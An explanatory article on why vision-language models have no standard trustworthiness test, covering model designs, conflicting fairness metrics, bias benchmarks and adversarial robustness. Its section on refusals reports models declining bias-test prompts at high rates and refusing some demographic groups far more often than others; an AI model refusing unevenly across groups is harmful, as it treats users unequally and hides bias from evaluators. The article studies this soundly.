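# Why vision-language models have no standard test of trustworthiness: fairness, robustness and explainability

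## Vision-language models, trustworthiness and the parts of a standard

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together and produces text, a label, or a score for how well an image and a sentence match. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, find pictures from a written query and guide robots. The terms "multimodal transformer" and "multimodal large language model" refer to overlapping classes of these models. Researchers have many ways to check whether a VLM treats groups of people alike, copes with altered input and gives explanations that are true to what it computed, but they haven't agreed on a standard method. Even when two groups test the same model for the same property, they often choose different data, procedures and scores, so readers can't compare results across studies to tell which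 model is safer to rely on.

### How a vision-language model works

In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides the work of almost every VLM into three steps: encode the raw input as vectors (lists of numbers), reason over those vectors, and decode the result into an output.

A typical encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns the pixel values of each patch into one vector. That vector is a token, the unit the model computes with. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Before testing, they doubled the resolution, which quadrupled the count to 1,024 tokens, because reading print and charts requires fine detail. Similarly, a program called a tokenizer splits text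 into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each piece.

At this point every token carries information about its own patch or word and nothing else. Attention layers do the mixing. For a given token $x$, the layer computes a matching score $a_j$ against each token $y_j$ that it may draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, write it this way:

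$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token for "dog" in the question "What colour is the dog?" can therefore take most of its new content from the patches that show the dog. A model stacks many such layers, so each vector in the later layers blends information from many patches and words.

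The output step depends on the model. A model that writes text assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. With random draws, the same model can give different answers to the same question about the same image, so testers have to decide how to handle this variation.

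### Four designs

Vision-language models combine image and text at different stages. A single-stream model combines them from the start. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) passes each image patch through a single linear layer, joins the patch and word tokens into one sequence, and runs one 12-layer transformer (a network built from attention layers) over it, with no separate vision network.

Tan and Bansal's model, LXMERT, is dual-stream. An object detector picks out 36 objects in the image, and each object, rather than each patch, becomes a token. Five layers process the objects and nine layers separately process the words, then five more layers let the objects and words draw on each other. Part of the training is predicting hidden words. In Tan and Bansal's example, the hidden word is "carrot", which is hard to predict from the sentence alone but easy with the image.

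Contrastive models never mix the tokens of the image and the text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP. An image encoder produces one vector for the whole image, and a text encoder produces one for the whole sentence. The matching score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point the same way. Training on a batch of $N$ image-text pairs raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used 400 million pairs from the internet. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a description of each candidate class, and the user takes the closest.

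Such shallow interaction between image and text hurts performance on harder tasks. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's output vectors for NLVR2, a test with two possible answers in which each item pairs a sentence with two photographs. The classifier reached 50.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The usual design today joins an image encoder to a large language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced a very simple version called LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder produces patch features, a trained matrix (the projector) converts them into vectors of the same size as word vectors, and the language model processes them like words. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) says existing VLMs, including the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, largely follow this modular design. The encoder and projector can be much smaller than the language model.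 Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, attached an encoder of about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion, and trained only a projector of 50 million between them.

The plan has exceptions. Brown and colleagues point to Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as recent large systems with no image encoder, roughly ViLT's idea at a much larger scale.

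These differences determine which tests a researcher can run. CLIP returns a score and no text, so researchers can't use a test of written explanations on it. An attribution map, or heat map, scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The map has 36 image entries for LXMERT and could have 1,024 for one of Brown and colleagues' models at the higher resolution, and it isn't obvious how to compare the two.

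Comparing finished models also can't show which factor caused a gap between their scores, because published VLMs differ in training data, architecture and computing budget all at once, as Brown and colleagues note. To address this, they trained every model from scratch on common data and matched the total computation. In these tests, an encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one trained separately beforehand, while models with no parameters reserved for vision did worse on visual questions. Few outside the large laboratories could afford to repeat such training for every property they care about.

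### Trustworthiness and trust

Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models*, define trustworthiness as an inherent property of what a system can do, and trust as the user's perception of that property. They take the distinction from research on organisations, where Mayer's framework explains trust by what one party believes about another's ability, benevolence and integrity. Users may trust a fluent model too much despite its high error rate, or trust a sound one too little after a single odd answer. Trust also depends on the task. Chiatti and colleagues contrast a model describing a video for entertainment with one describing a video for a diagnosis.

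Questionnaires and user studies measure trust, and only tests of the system's behaviour can measure trustworthiness. The rest of the subject concerns trustworthiness, mostly fairness, robustness and explainability. Fairness means that a model does not serve some groups of people worse than others or attach harmful associations to them. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes, whether by chance or because of an attack. Explainability is how well people can get an accurate and understandable account of why the model gave a particular output.

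Dividing trustworthiness into fairness, robustness and explainability is a convention, and writers on the topic disagree somewhat about what to measure, even before they consider how to measure it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) also includes privacy, alignment with human values, and the calibration of uncertainty (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). It separates interpretability, which concerns a model's inner mechanisms, from explainability, which concerns reasons a layperson could follow. Chiatti and colleagues place fairness and security under integrity, alongside predictability.

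### The 2023 survey and its diagnosis

The call for a common standard comes from *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (Vatsa, Jain and Singh, 2024), a short survey of research on VLMs under the headings of bias, robustness and interpretability. The survey was written in 2023 and appeared in the March 2024 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

Their complaint is most direct on bias, where they see a "lack of standard metrics and common protocol" for multimodal models. The seven bias studies in their summary table use seven different measures.

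Vatsa and colleagues describe a dispute over the robustness of image-only models that a shared protocol might have prevented. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and then Shao and colleagues, had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. Bai and colleagues and Pinto and colleagues replied that the comparison had used unfair settings, and found no general advantage for transformers except on images unlike the training data. Vatsa and colleagues also object that most of these studies attacked transformers with methods devised for convolutional networks, which may miss weaknesses peculiar to transformers. For VLMs, they ask for a common framework that would make comparison possible, but concede that differences in architecture make one hard to build.

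On interpretability, they find that many studies use probing tasks, which are small tests of a single ability, such as counting objects or understanding verbs. These tasks measure the ability they were built to test but generalise poorly. Some need an extra trained classifier, so they work only with certain models.

They conclude from this that the field lacks an analysis of trustworthiness as a whole, and write that a "formalized and standardized framework" could help set baselines for the growing number of architectures. They name faithfulness tests, which check whether an explanation matches what the model computed, as one basic need. They also cite the use of VLMs in security-critical applications as a reason to need dependable models.

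This claim is the judgement of three people who had read widely, and they present the point about bias as something they "feel". They did not count how many studies shared a dataset or a procedure. They first describe a lack of common metrics only for bias, and extend the complaint to missing standard protocols in their closing discussion. They also don't say what the framework should contain. Still, the claim looks like a fair description of the literature they read, and the seven measures in seven studies are hard to dispute.

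That literature was mostly about an earlier generation of models. The survey's bias table lists VisualBERT, LXMERT, ViLT, CLIP and several captioning systems, though its section on robustness includes a 2023 study of attacks on larger "foundation models". The difference in generation affects how models can be tested. During part of its training, LXMERT chose its answers from a fixed table of 9,500 candidates, and such answers can be scored by simple comparison. A current chat system writes free text of any length, so someone must decide which answer, if any, the text contains. The survey's evidence can't show whether research on current chat systems has the same gap, and several groups have since published broad benchmarks.

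### The six parts of a standard

Vatsa and colleagues leave the contents of the framework open, so it helps to define the six parts a measurement standard needs before asking who has supplied them. Lee and colleagues' experiment on GLM-5.2 conveniently illustrates these parts because they report their procedure in unusual detail.

- A construct: the property that the tester wants to know about. Fairness is a construct, and a gap in error rates between two groups is one number that someone might choose to stand for it. Lee and colleagues wanted to know what images add to the answers of a language model that had no vision of its own.
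- Test data: a fixed set of items with known correct answers. They used, among others, BLINK, a collection of 14 visual tasks. Eight of these require the model to compare several images, and those eight supply 1,108 questions.
- A protocol: the fixed procedure, including the wording of prompts, any changes to the input, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. The test data are strictly a part of it, but they deserve their own line because laboratories so often share the data and nothing else. Lee and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, capped each response at 131,072 tokens, fixed the random seed and used the benchmark's official program for extracting answers.
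- A metric with its uncertainty: the formula that turns responses into a number, and a range for that number. Theirs is accuracy, with 95% intervals of between 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points either way.
- Reference results: scores that give the number a meaning, one of the two senses of "baseline". Lee and colleagues give the score for random guessing and the score of the same model without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions about images, GLM-5.2 reached 56.8%. Guessing yields 12.2%, and the model with no image to look at still scored 42.3%. Without that last figure a reader would credit vision with far more than the 14.5 points it added.
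- An acceptance threshold: the level below which nobody should use the system for a stated purpose, which is the other sense of "baseline". A research comparison can do without one. A hospital deciding whether to install a model can't.

A poor choice in one part of a standard can reverse a finding. Shukor and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models without an image encoder match or slightly beat those with one, mainly at small sizes. Brown and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute the conflict partly to a training setting that may have held the encoder back, and partly to the metric. Shukor and colleagues averaged the models' prediction errors over plain text, mixed documents and captions, which hid the signal from vision. On captions alone, the models without an encoder did worse. This is Brown and colleagues' own interpretation of a result that conflicts with theirs, though their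 caption measure did track accuracy on visual questions across model sizes and budgets.

Differences in protocol are harder to notice because the metric's name stays the same. Suppose laboratories A and B both test GLM-5.2 on BLINK's 1,108 multi-image questions and report accuracy. They use the same model responses and differ only in how they handle a response that contains no recognisable answer.

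The case is close to real. When Lee and colleagues showed GLM-5.2 the images, the official program could not extract an answer from 44.5% of its responses. Without the images, the figure was 1.7%. Their scoring rule replaces each unreadable response with a random guess, which is right 37.1% of the time on these questions. Laboratory A follows that rule, while Laboratory B counts unreadable responses as wrong. About 16.5 points of A's 39.6% accuracy come from correct random guesses (0.445 × 37.1), so B's figure is about 23%. The table adds a third rule, under which the tester leaves out unreadable responses. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published rates.

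| An unreadable response counts as | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Effect of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random guess (Lee and colleagues; laboratory A) | 39.6% | 37.8% | +1.8 points |
| Wrong (laboratory B) | about 23% | about 37% | about −14 points |
| Nothing; the tester leaves it out | about 42% | about 38% | about +4 points |

The estimates are based on the assumption that guesses succeed at the average rate. If unreadable responses cluster in tasks with more answer options, the estimates would change somewhat, but not enough to close the gap. Laboratory A would report that images help a little, and laboratory B would report that they do serious harm. With an acceptance threshold of 30%, the model would pass at one laboratory and fail at the other.

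The uncertainty range for A's figure is roughly three points either way, but it covers only chance variation in which questions went into the test. It leaves out the choice of scoring rule, which changes the result by more than 16 points.

Neither laboratory has made a mistake. If the construct is what the model can work out from several images when it commits to an answer, B's number understates the model's ability. If the construct is whether a person could rely on the system, an answer that nobody can extract is a failure, and A's number overstates the model's reliability. Lee and colleagues say that the failure lies "upstream of accuracy" and that the images cause it. In another experiment in the same paper, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, a method that rules out unreadable answers. They also published the rate of unreadable responses, which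 is needed to convert one laboratory's figure into the other's.

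## Fairness: many measures and no common one

The two laboratories that scored GLM-5.2 so differently agreed that they were measuring accuracy, but researchers who measure fairness often measure different properties. The word "fairness" covers at least four, and a model can have one and lack another.

### Four properties called fairness

Suppose a hospital uses a VLM to flag chest scans that may show a disease, and wants to know whether the model treats two groups of patients alike.

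- Equal error rates: the model finds the same share of the sick patients in each group (the detection rate) and wrongly flags the same share of the healthy ones (the false-positive rate).
- Equal precision: of the patients the model flags, the same share in each group is really sick, so a flag means the same thing whoever it concerns.
- Counterfactual fairness: the model would give the same output for a patient who belonged to the other group and was otherwise identical. Testers imitate this with pairs of images that differ only in the depicted person's group.
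- Freedom from stereotype association: the model doesn't link a group with a trait or role, for example by matching the word "nurse" to pictures of women more readily than to pictures of men.

Equal error rates and equal precision are kinds of group fairness. A tester needs the correct answers to check either of them, but not to look for counterfactual differences or stereotypes.

A model can easily have one of these fairness properties without the other. If one group mostly attends a clinic whose old scanner produces blurry scans, and the model misreads blurry scans, it could miss far more disease in that group than in others. It could do so while ignoring group membership completely, and so being counterfactually fair.

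### Equal error rates against equal precision

In a hypothetical test, a model screens 100 patients from each of two groups. In group A 50 have the disease, and in group B 20 do. The model detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In group A it flags 40 sick patients and 5 healthy ones, a precision of 40/45, or 89%. In group B it flags 16 sick patients and 8 healthy ones, a precision of 16/24, or 67%, so a flagged patient in group B is three times as likely to be healthy as one in group A.

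The hospital could try to fix this by improving the model for group B until it wrongly flags only 2 healthy patients and still detects 16 sick ones. Precision would then be 89% in both groups. But the false-positive rate in group B would be 2/80, or 2.5%, so healthy patients in group A would be four times as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B.

The cause is the base rate $p$, the share of each group that has the disease. With a detection rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

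$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If $t$ and $f$ stay the same and $p$ falls, precision must fall too. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to show that no classifier can have equal precision, equal detection rates and equal false-positive rates in two groups with different base rates. The result assumes only that the model detects some true cases and raises some false alarms. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that output a risk rather than a yes or no. It considers three requirements: a score of 70% should mean a 70% risk in every group, sick people should have the same average score in every group, and so should healthy people. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

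The usual replies accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. One is to settle for near-equality, which works if the base rates are close. If group B had 45 sick patients instead of 20, its precision would be 87%. Another is to choose the criterion by the harm at stake, so a screening programme meant to avoid missed disease would put detection rates first. Critics also point out that base rates come from records, and if doctors have overlooked the disease in group B for years, the figure of 20 is itself a result of unfairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in 2021 and argued that a perfectly fair predictor can violate most of these criteria, so they are not requirements of fairness and there is no dilemma.

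None of these replies yields a single number for group fairness, so a standard would have to specify a criterion for each use before testing began. But the theorem explains little of the disorder in VLM research, because it applies to models whose outputs can be right or wrong. Many bias tests for VLMs have no right answer, or the only right answer is that it is impossible to tell.

### Seven studies that nobody could line up

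The seven bias studies in the survey by Vatsa and colleagues differ in much more than the names of their measures. The middle column of the table below condenses the survey's descriptions.

| Measure | What the study examined | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded WEAT and SEAT | Gender and race in joint image-text vectors | ViLBERT, VisualBERT |
| Association scores | Gender, with changes to the image or the words | VL-BERT |
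| Leakage in Image Captioning | Gender and race in captions | NIC, SAT, Att2In, UpDn, Transformer, Oscar, NIC+ |
| CounterBias | Social bias, by counterfactual comparison | ALBEF, TCL, ViLT |
| Vision-language relevance and bias scores | Choice of stereotyped captions (gender, profession, race, religion) | VisualBERT, LXMERT, ViLT, CLIP, ALBEF, FLAVA |
| Bias Transfer Score | Bias before and after further training | ResNet, BiT, CLIP, MoCo, SimCLR |
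| ImageCaptioner² | Emotional and racial bias in captions | NIC, SAT, Att2In, UpDn, Transformer, Oscar, NIC+ |

No model appears in more than two of the seven studies. The two captioning studies are the best suited to comparison because they test the same models, but they cover different biases, so a disagreement between their results might have nothing to do with the models. Four of the five models in the study of further training take no text input.

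### What counts as a biased answer

Newer benchmarks more often share a source. Many are based on *BBQ* (2021), a set of questions that Parrish and colleagues wrote for text-only models. Each scenario has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't settle which of two people the question describes, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the other, an added fact identifies the person. The text models of the time got at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of their errors followed the stereotype. *Melange* (2026) turns BBQ's scenarios into synthetic images, while SB-Bench, also based on BBQ, uses real photographs.

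Because the questions come in paired versions, a model that always answers "Unknown" gets every question with a definite answer wrong. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops this safeguard. It takes only ambiguous questions from BBQ, and the right answer is always some form of "Cannot determine", so a model that always answers that way scores 100%.

*VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model two people side by side and asks it to pick, for instance, which of them is dishonest. The polarity score for an identity is how often the model picks that identity for favourable traits minus how often it picks it for unfavourable ones. This score measures stereotype association, and the questions have no correct answer. StereoSet, an older text benchmark, has no correct answers either. It labels a completion as stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or unrelated, as *Beyond Bias Scores*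 (2025) explains.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding of bias. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) asks a model whether the first person in a pair of photographs is more educated than the second, then swaps the pair, reverses the question and looks for answers that change. A model that answers "Yes" to everything therefore shows no bias. On Li and colleagues' test, the same model would be wrong every time and have a bias rate of 100%. Both papers call what they measure social bias, but Huang and colleagues look for differences in how a model judges people, while Li and colleagues look for judgements made without evidence.

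### Refusals

Many current models decline to guess about the people in a photograph. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) drew 300 random prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks and had people label the refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | SB-Bench | ModScan | VLA-gender | Pairs |
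|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 49 | 97 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90 | 94 | 90 | 35 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80 | 63 | 71 | 61 |
| Gemma3-27B | 80 | 61 | 86 | 41 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost no answers that could be scored. GPT-5's average over the four benchmarks, about 70%, is within the range of the three open models (67% to 77%), although Hirota and colleagues present refusal as mostly a problem with proprietary models.

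They count as a refusal any output that they can't use to compare groups, including "Unsure". On SB-Bench, which keeps BBQ's three answer options, this includes the answer that BBQ's scheme marks as correct. Li and colleagues also ran SB-Bench and reported 95.8% accuracy for GPT-5.5. The 83% refusals and the 95.8% accuracy may well describe much the same behaviour, which Li and colleagues treat as fairness and the other team treats as missing data. The models and samples differ, however, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

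Huang and colleagues, by contrast, class a refusal as unbiased, and *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (2024), a study of text models, recodes refusals as "Unknown". This is reasonable for a question that nobody should answer, but it hides unequal treatment when a model refuses one group more often than another.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested how refusals affect bias measurements, using three small text models and questions about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health problems. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many audits discard refusals and so miss that gap. Including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. On one word-list measure, the answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as biased as those about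 Americans when refusals were left out, and 1.95 times as biased when they were included, because a polite refusal contains no biased words.

A second word list did register the refusals, but only because it contains "can" and the program split "can't" in two. In their other set of questions, about decisions such as housing assistance, the refusal rate for North Koreans was 1.76 times that for Americans. It would have been 1.15 if the researchers hadn't noticed that their search pattern missed 20 refusals with a curly apostrophe. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers, which seems right and takes almost no extra work.

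Their evidence comes from one model that refused and involves no images, but some VLMs show similar gaps. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 35.4% of the time for images of Black people and 50.8% for images of Asian people. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Refusals are also hard to detect reliably, and *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a language model to do it because fixed rules miss too many forms of refusal.

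Some systems have the opposite defect and cannot abstain. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examines an image encoder that marks the region matching a written prompt. Its weights over the image patches must add up to one, so it marks somebody whatever the prompt. The flatness of its heat map is no better than chance at distinguishing prompts it should act on from prompts it should decline. A benchmark that rewards abstention therefore can't give this model any credit.

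### A photograph that the question ignores

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues replaced questions about the person in the picture with prompts that begin with "I've attached my photo" and go on to an unrelated task. No model refused any of the sampled prompts. The photos come from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled with two gender and seven racial categories. When the researchers compare genders, they match the sets for race and age.

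Twenty models each did three tasks. In the first, the model writes short stories about imaginary people, 500 per group, and a language model extracts details such as each character's job, education and personality. In another, the model explains 120 college-level terms from fields such as physics and music, and the language model picks the more technical of two explanations written for different groups. The language model's picks matched those of human judges on 97 of 100 pairs. The third task is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in six subjects.

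All three tasks use total variation distance (TVD), which measures how far an outcome is from an even split between $n$ groups:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|P_{\text{observed}}(i) - \frac{1}{n}\right|, \qquad \text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{TVD}}{1 - 1/n}$$

$P_{\text{observed}}(i)$ is group $i$'s share of the outcome. If 60 of 100 stories featuring a mechanic are written for men and 40 for women, the TVD is 0.1 and the score is 20. A score of 0 means an even split, and 100 means one group has the entire share. For the exams, the shares come from each group's accuracy.

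Every model had some disparity. Stories for men featured more mechanics and stories for women more nurses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users harder explanations of physics terms. The proprietary models averaged 18.99 on stories, against 29.29 for the open models (lower is better), but the two groups were almost equal on explanations, at 4.49 and 4.71.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the task. The next table gives gender scores for six of them, with ranks calculated from the full results (1st is least biased). The exam column ranks only 17 models because Hirota and colleagues left out three that scored close to chance.

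| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.33 (1st) | 4.91 (16th) | 1.10 (4th) |
| GPT-5 | 14.53 (2nd) | 3.59 (13th) | 0.50 (1st) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.41 (3rd) | 3.20 (8th) | 2.64 (15th) |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.64 (5th) | 11.64 (19th) | 1.43 (8th) |
| InternVL3-38B | 41.73 (17th) | 3.38 (11th) | 0.88 (2nd) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.03 (20th) | 2.85 (5th) | 1.36 (7th) |

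Correlations between bias scores on different tasks range from −0.11 to 0.21. Within a task, gender and racial bias are more strongly correlated (0.49, 0.60 and 0.93). Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias isn't a single property of a model. A buyer who chose a model by its bias score on stories would learn almost nothing about bias in its explanations.

Some of the reshuffling may be noise. TVD can't go below zero, so chance alone produces a positive score. Even if the user had no effect on the model's output, a job that appears in ten stories would score about 25 on average, because ten coin tosses seldom split evenly, and a job in 100 stories would score about 8. Hirota and colleagues average over the extracted jobs and traits and don't report what an unbiased model would score at their sample sizes, so it's hard to tell how much of GPT-5's 14.53 is bias, though a score of 48 is much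 harder to explain by chance.

They also report that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended, from 1.48 on exams to 27.23 on stories, but the scales aren't really comparable. Accuracies of 90% for one gender and 80% for the other would be a serious gap in an exam, yet they score only about 6.

### When an answer may depend on who is asking

The method of Hirota and colleagues explicitly assumes that when a task has nothing to do with the user, an unbiased model's output is statistically independent of the user's demographics. They make an exception for demographic details, so a model may give the character in a story the user's gender. They defend the assumption by arguing that a face shows nothing about what a person knows, so a model that simplifies an explanation for a woman must have guessed her knowledge from her sex. That guess is stereotyping and breaches counterfactual fairness.

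This is hard to dispute for exam questions, because the right option is the same for everyone. It is also persuasive for explanations, though the prompt includes the phrase "so that I can understand it", which encourages the model to tailor its answer to the person asking.

Hirota and colleagues leave out age because it is reasonable to simplify an explanation for a child. Yet a child's photograph also shows only demographics, and a model that simplifies has inferred the child's knowledge from them. Age differs from gender here because a seven-year-old's age is very good evidence about whether they know linear algebra, while a woman's gender is almost none. The working rule therefore permits some inferences from appearance and forbids others, rather than requiring independence, so someone has to decide which inferences to permit.

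The premise is weakest for stories. The prompt tells the model to state the character's gender, and the model may match it to the user's. If it does, and also gives male and female characters jobs in the proportions of the real workforce, the user's gender would predict the character's job. The score would then rise, although the model assumed nothing about the user. To score zero, the model would have to give male and female characters the same mix of jobs. That may be a good ideal for fiction, but it is an additional requirement. Li and colleagues, by contrast, do not count plain statistical differences, such as women wearing skirts more often than men, as bias.

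Outside these tasks, a model is sometimes right to adapt its answer to the user. The safe dose of a medicine can differ between men and women, and a model that ignored this would give answers that were independent of the user's demographics but wrong. A user who writes that she teaches physics should get a more advanced explanation. TVD can't distinguish good adaptation from bad. It also doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a model that gave women more technical detail would score the same as one that gave men more.

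### Backgrounds that differ along with the people

Some benchmarks avoid refusals by asking a model to describe a photograph, and then compare the words it uses for different groups. But photographs of different groups also differ in their surroundings. Hirota and colleagues note, for example, that kitchen utensils appear more often with women. A model that describes every picture correctly will therefore still use different words for women and men.

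The word lists in VISBIAS look like a case of this. Huang and colleagues collected 140 photographs for each of five racial groups from an image search, ten for each combination of gender and occupation. The words that GPT-4V used disproportionately for Asian people include "desk", "laptop", "statue" and "gavel". For Hispanic people they include "bakery" and "baguettes". These words probably describe things in the pictures that the search happened to return. Other words, such as "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women, can't result from unequal numbers of photographs, because each occupation has the same number for each gender. They could still reflect what the people were wearing.

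Hirota and colleagues tested how much image backgrounds affect their own method. They gave InternVL3-14B close-up faces and then everyday scenes, and its vocabulary shifted much less when it wrote stories than when it described the images. This is expected, because the story task doesn't mention the image. The result shows that backgrounds matter less in the story task, but it doesn't establish whether hair, clothing or lighting drives the remaining differences.

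Synthetic images come closer to changing only the demographic group. Li and colleagues generate sets of images that vary race but keep age, gender and other visual details the same. They concede that such images may not capture the variety of real ones.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Li and colleagues mainly criticize existing benchmarks for being fixed. Developers can train on public questions, and a cautious model learns to deflect the obvious ones. DeepBias therefore adapts its questions to the model being tested. One language model writes new questions and learns from those to which the tested model gave a committed answer. A second language model then uses the tested model's replies to rewrite each question over three rounds.

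On questions about age, the effect was large and reversed the ranking of the three models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 94.3% accuracy to 40.8%, InternVL3-8B from 92.2% to 46.0%, and Gemma-3-27B from 89.6% to 51.3%.

That reversal is less informative than it looks, because by the end each model was answering questions written to target its own weaknesses. To compare models, Li and colleagues had to freeze a common set of 55,204 test items, which they built by attacking five models at once. Those five models are at a disadvantage on it. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 91.0%, while some older open models scored below 25%. Once public, the set can leak into training data like any other fixed benchmark.

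Even benchmarks that share a source and a metric can disagree about which model is better. Li and colleagues ran seven models on their own benchmark, DeepBias, and on SB-Bench and VLBiasBench. All three derive from BBQ and report accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 8.5 points higher than InternVL3-8B on SB-Bench and 16.8 points higher on DeepBias, but 13.2 points lower on VLBiasBench.

Rewriting can also change what a question measures. In one example from the paper, the original question is whether the person shown has difficulty learning new technology. After three rounds of rewriting, the question is whether a volunteer in a hurry would expect this person to need more help than others. A "Yes" might reflect the model's own stereotype, or it might be an accurate prediction of the volunteer's. Li and colleagues had people check 1,500 items from the three categories, who judged that 95.2% measured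 harmful bias and had abstention as the right answer. This example suggests that the checkers' standard was generous, and that some of the fall in accuracy comes from questions about other people's prejudices.

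## Robustness, and whether the model uses the image

Li and colleagues' adaptive bias test searches for questions that a particular model gets wrong. Researchers can test robustness in the same way, by searching for damaging inputs, or they can use changes not designed to cause errors. They call both "robustness", but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Natural and adversarial change

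Natural changes include blur, rain, bad lighting, scans from a hospital with unfamiliar equipment, and a missing modality, such as a question that arrives without its image. These changes occur without regard to the model's weaknesses, so testers usually report average accuracy over many changed inputs and compare it with accuracy on the originals. An adversary studies the model before choosing a change. If 99 of 100 small alterations to a photograph leave the answer right, average accuracy is high, but an adversary will choose the one that makes the answer wrong.

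Vatsa and colleagues define robustness in terms of security, but the studies they group under that heading cover both kinds of change and others. Ma and colleagues withheld the image or the text, and found that transformers were sensitive to the missing input and that the best way to combine image and text depended on the dataset. Mishra and colleagues corrupted the training labels instead of the input, and measured how quickly accuracy changed as the corruption increased. These results all concern robustness, but they can't be compared with each other.

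For adversarial change, the standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under every perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta,\,q_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $q_i$ the question about it, $y_i$ the correct answer, $f$ the model's answer and $\delta$ the perturbation. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if any allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. Researchers often measure a perturbation's size by its largest change to any single colour value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, no value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to see. A robust accuracy can't be interpreted without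 its $\varepsilon$, since at $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the same as ordinary accuracy.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every perturbation, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ each can take up to 17 settings. Testers instead use an attack, a procedure that searches for a perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. If the search finds none, a better search might have, so the measured share of surviving images is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

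In an invented example, a model answers correctly on 820 of 1,000 images. A weak attack that takes a few steps from one starting point leaves 610 correct answers, and a strong attack that searches for longer leaves 240. Both attacks stay within the same $\varepsilon$. From correct counts, one laboratory can report that the model is 61% robust and another that it is 24% robust. Together, the two results show only that the true figure is at most 24%.

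Two attacks together can also cause more errors than either one alone. If a model answers correctly on 820 images and each attack defeats a different 210 of them, each leaves 610 correct answers, but only 400 images withstand both. Some methods instead give a lower bound on accuracy under attack by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change an answer, but such proofs are hard to obtain for large models.

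### Transformers against convolutional networks

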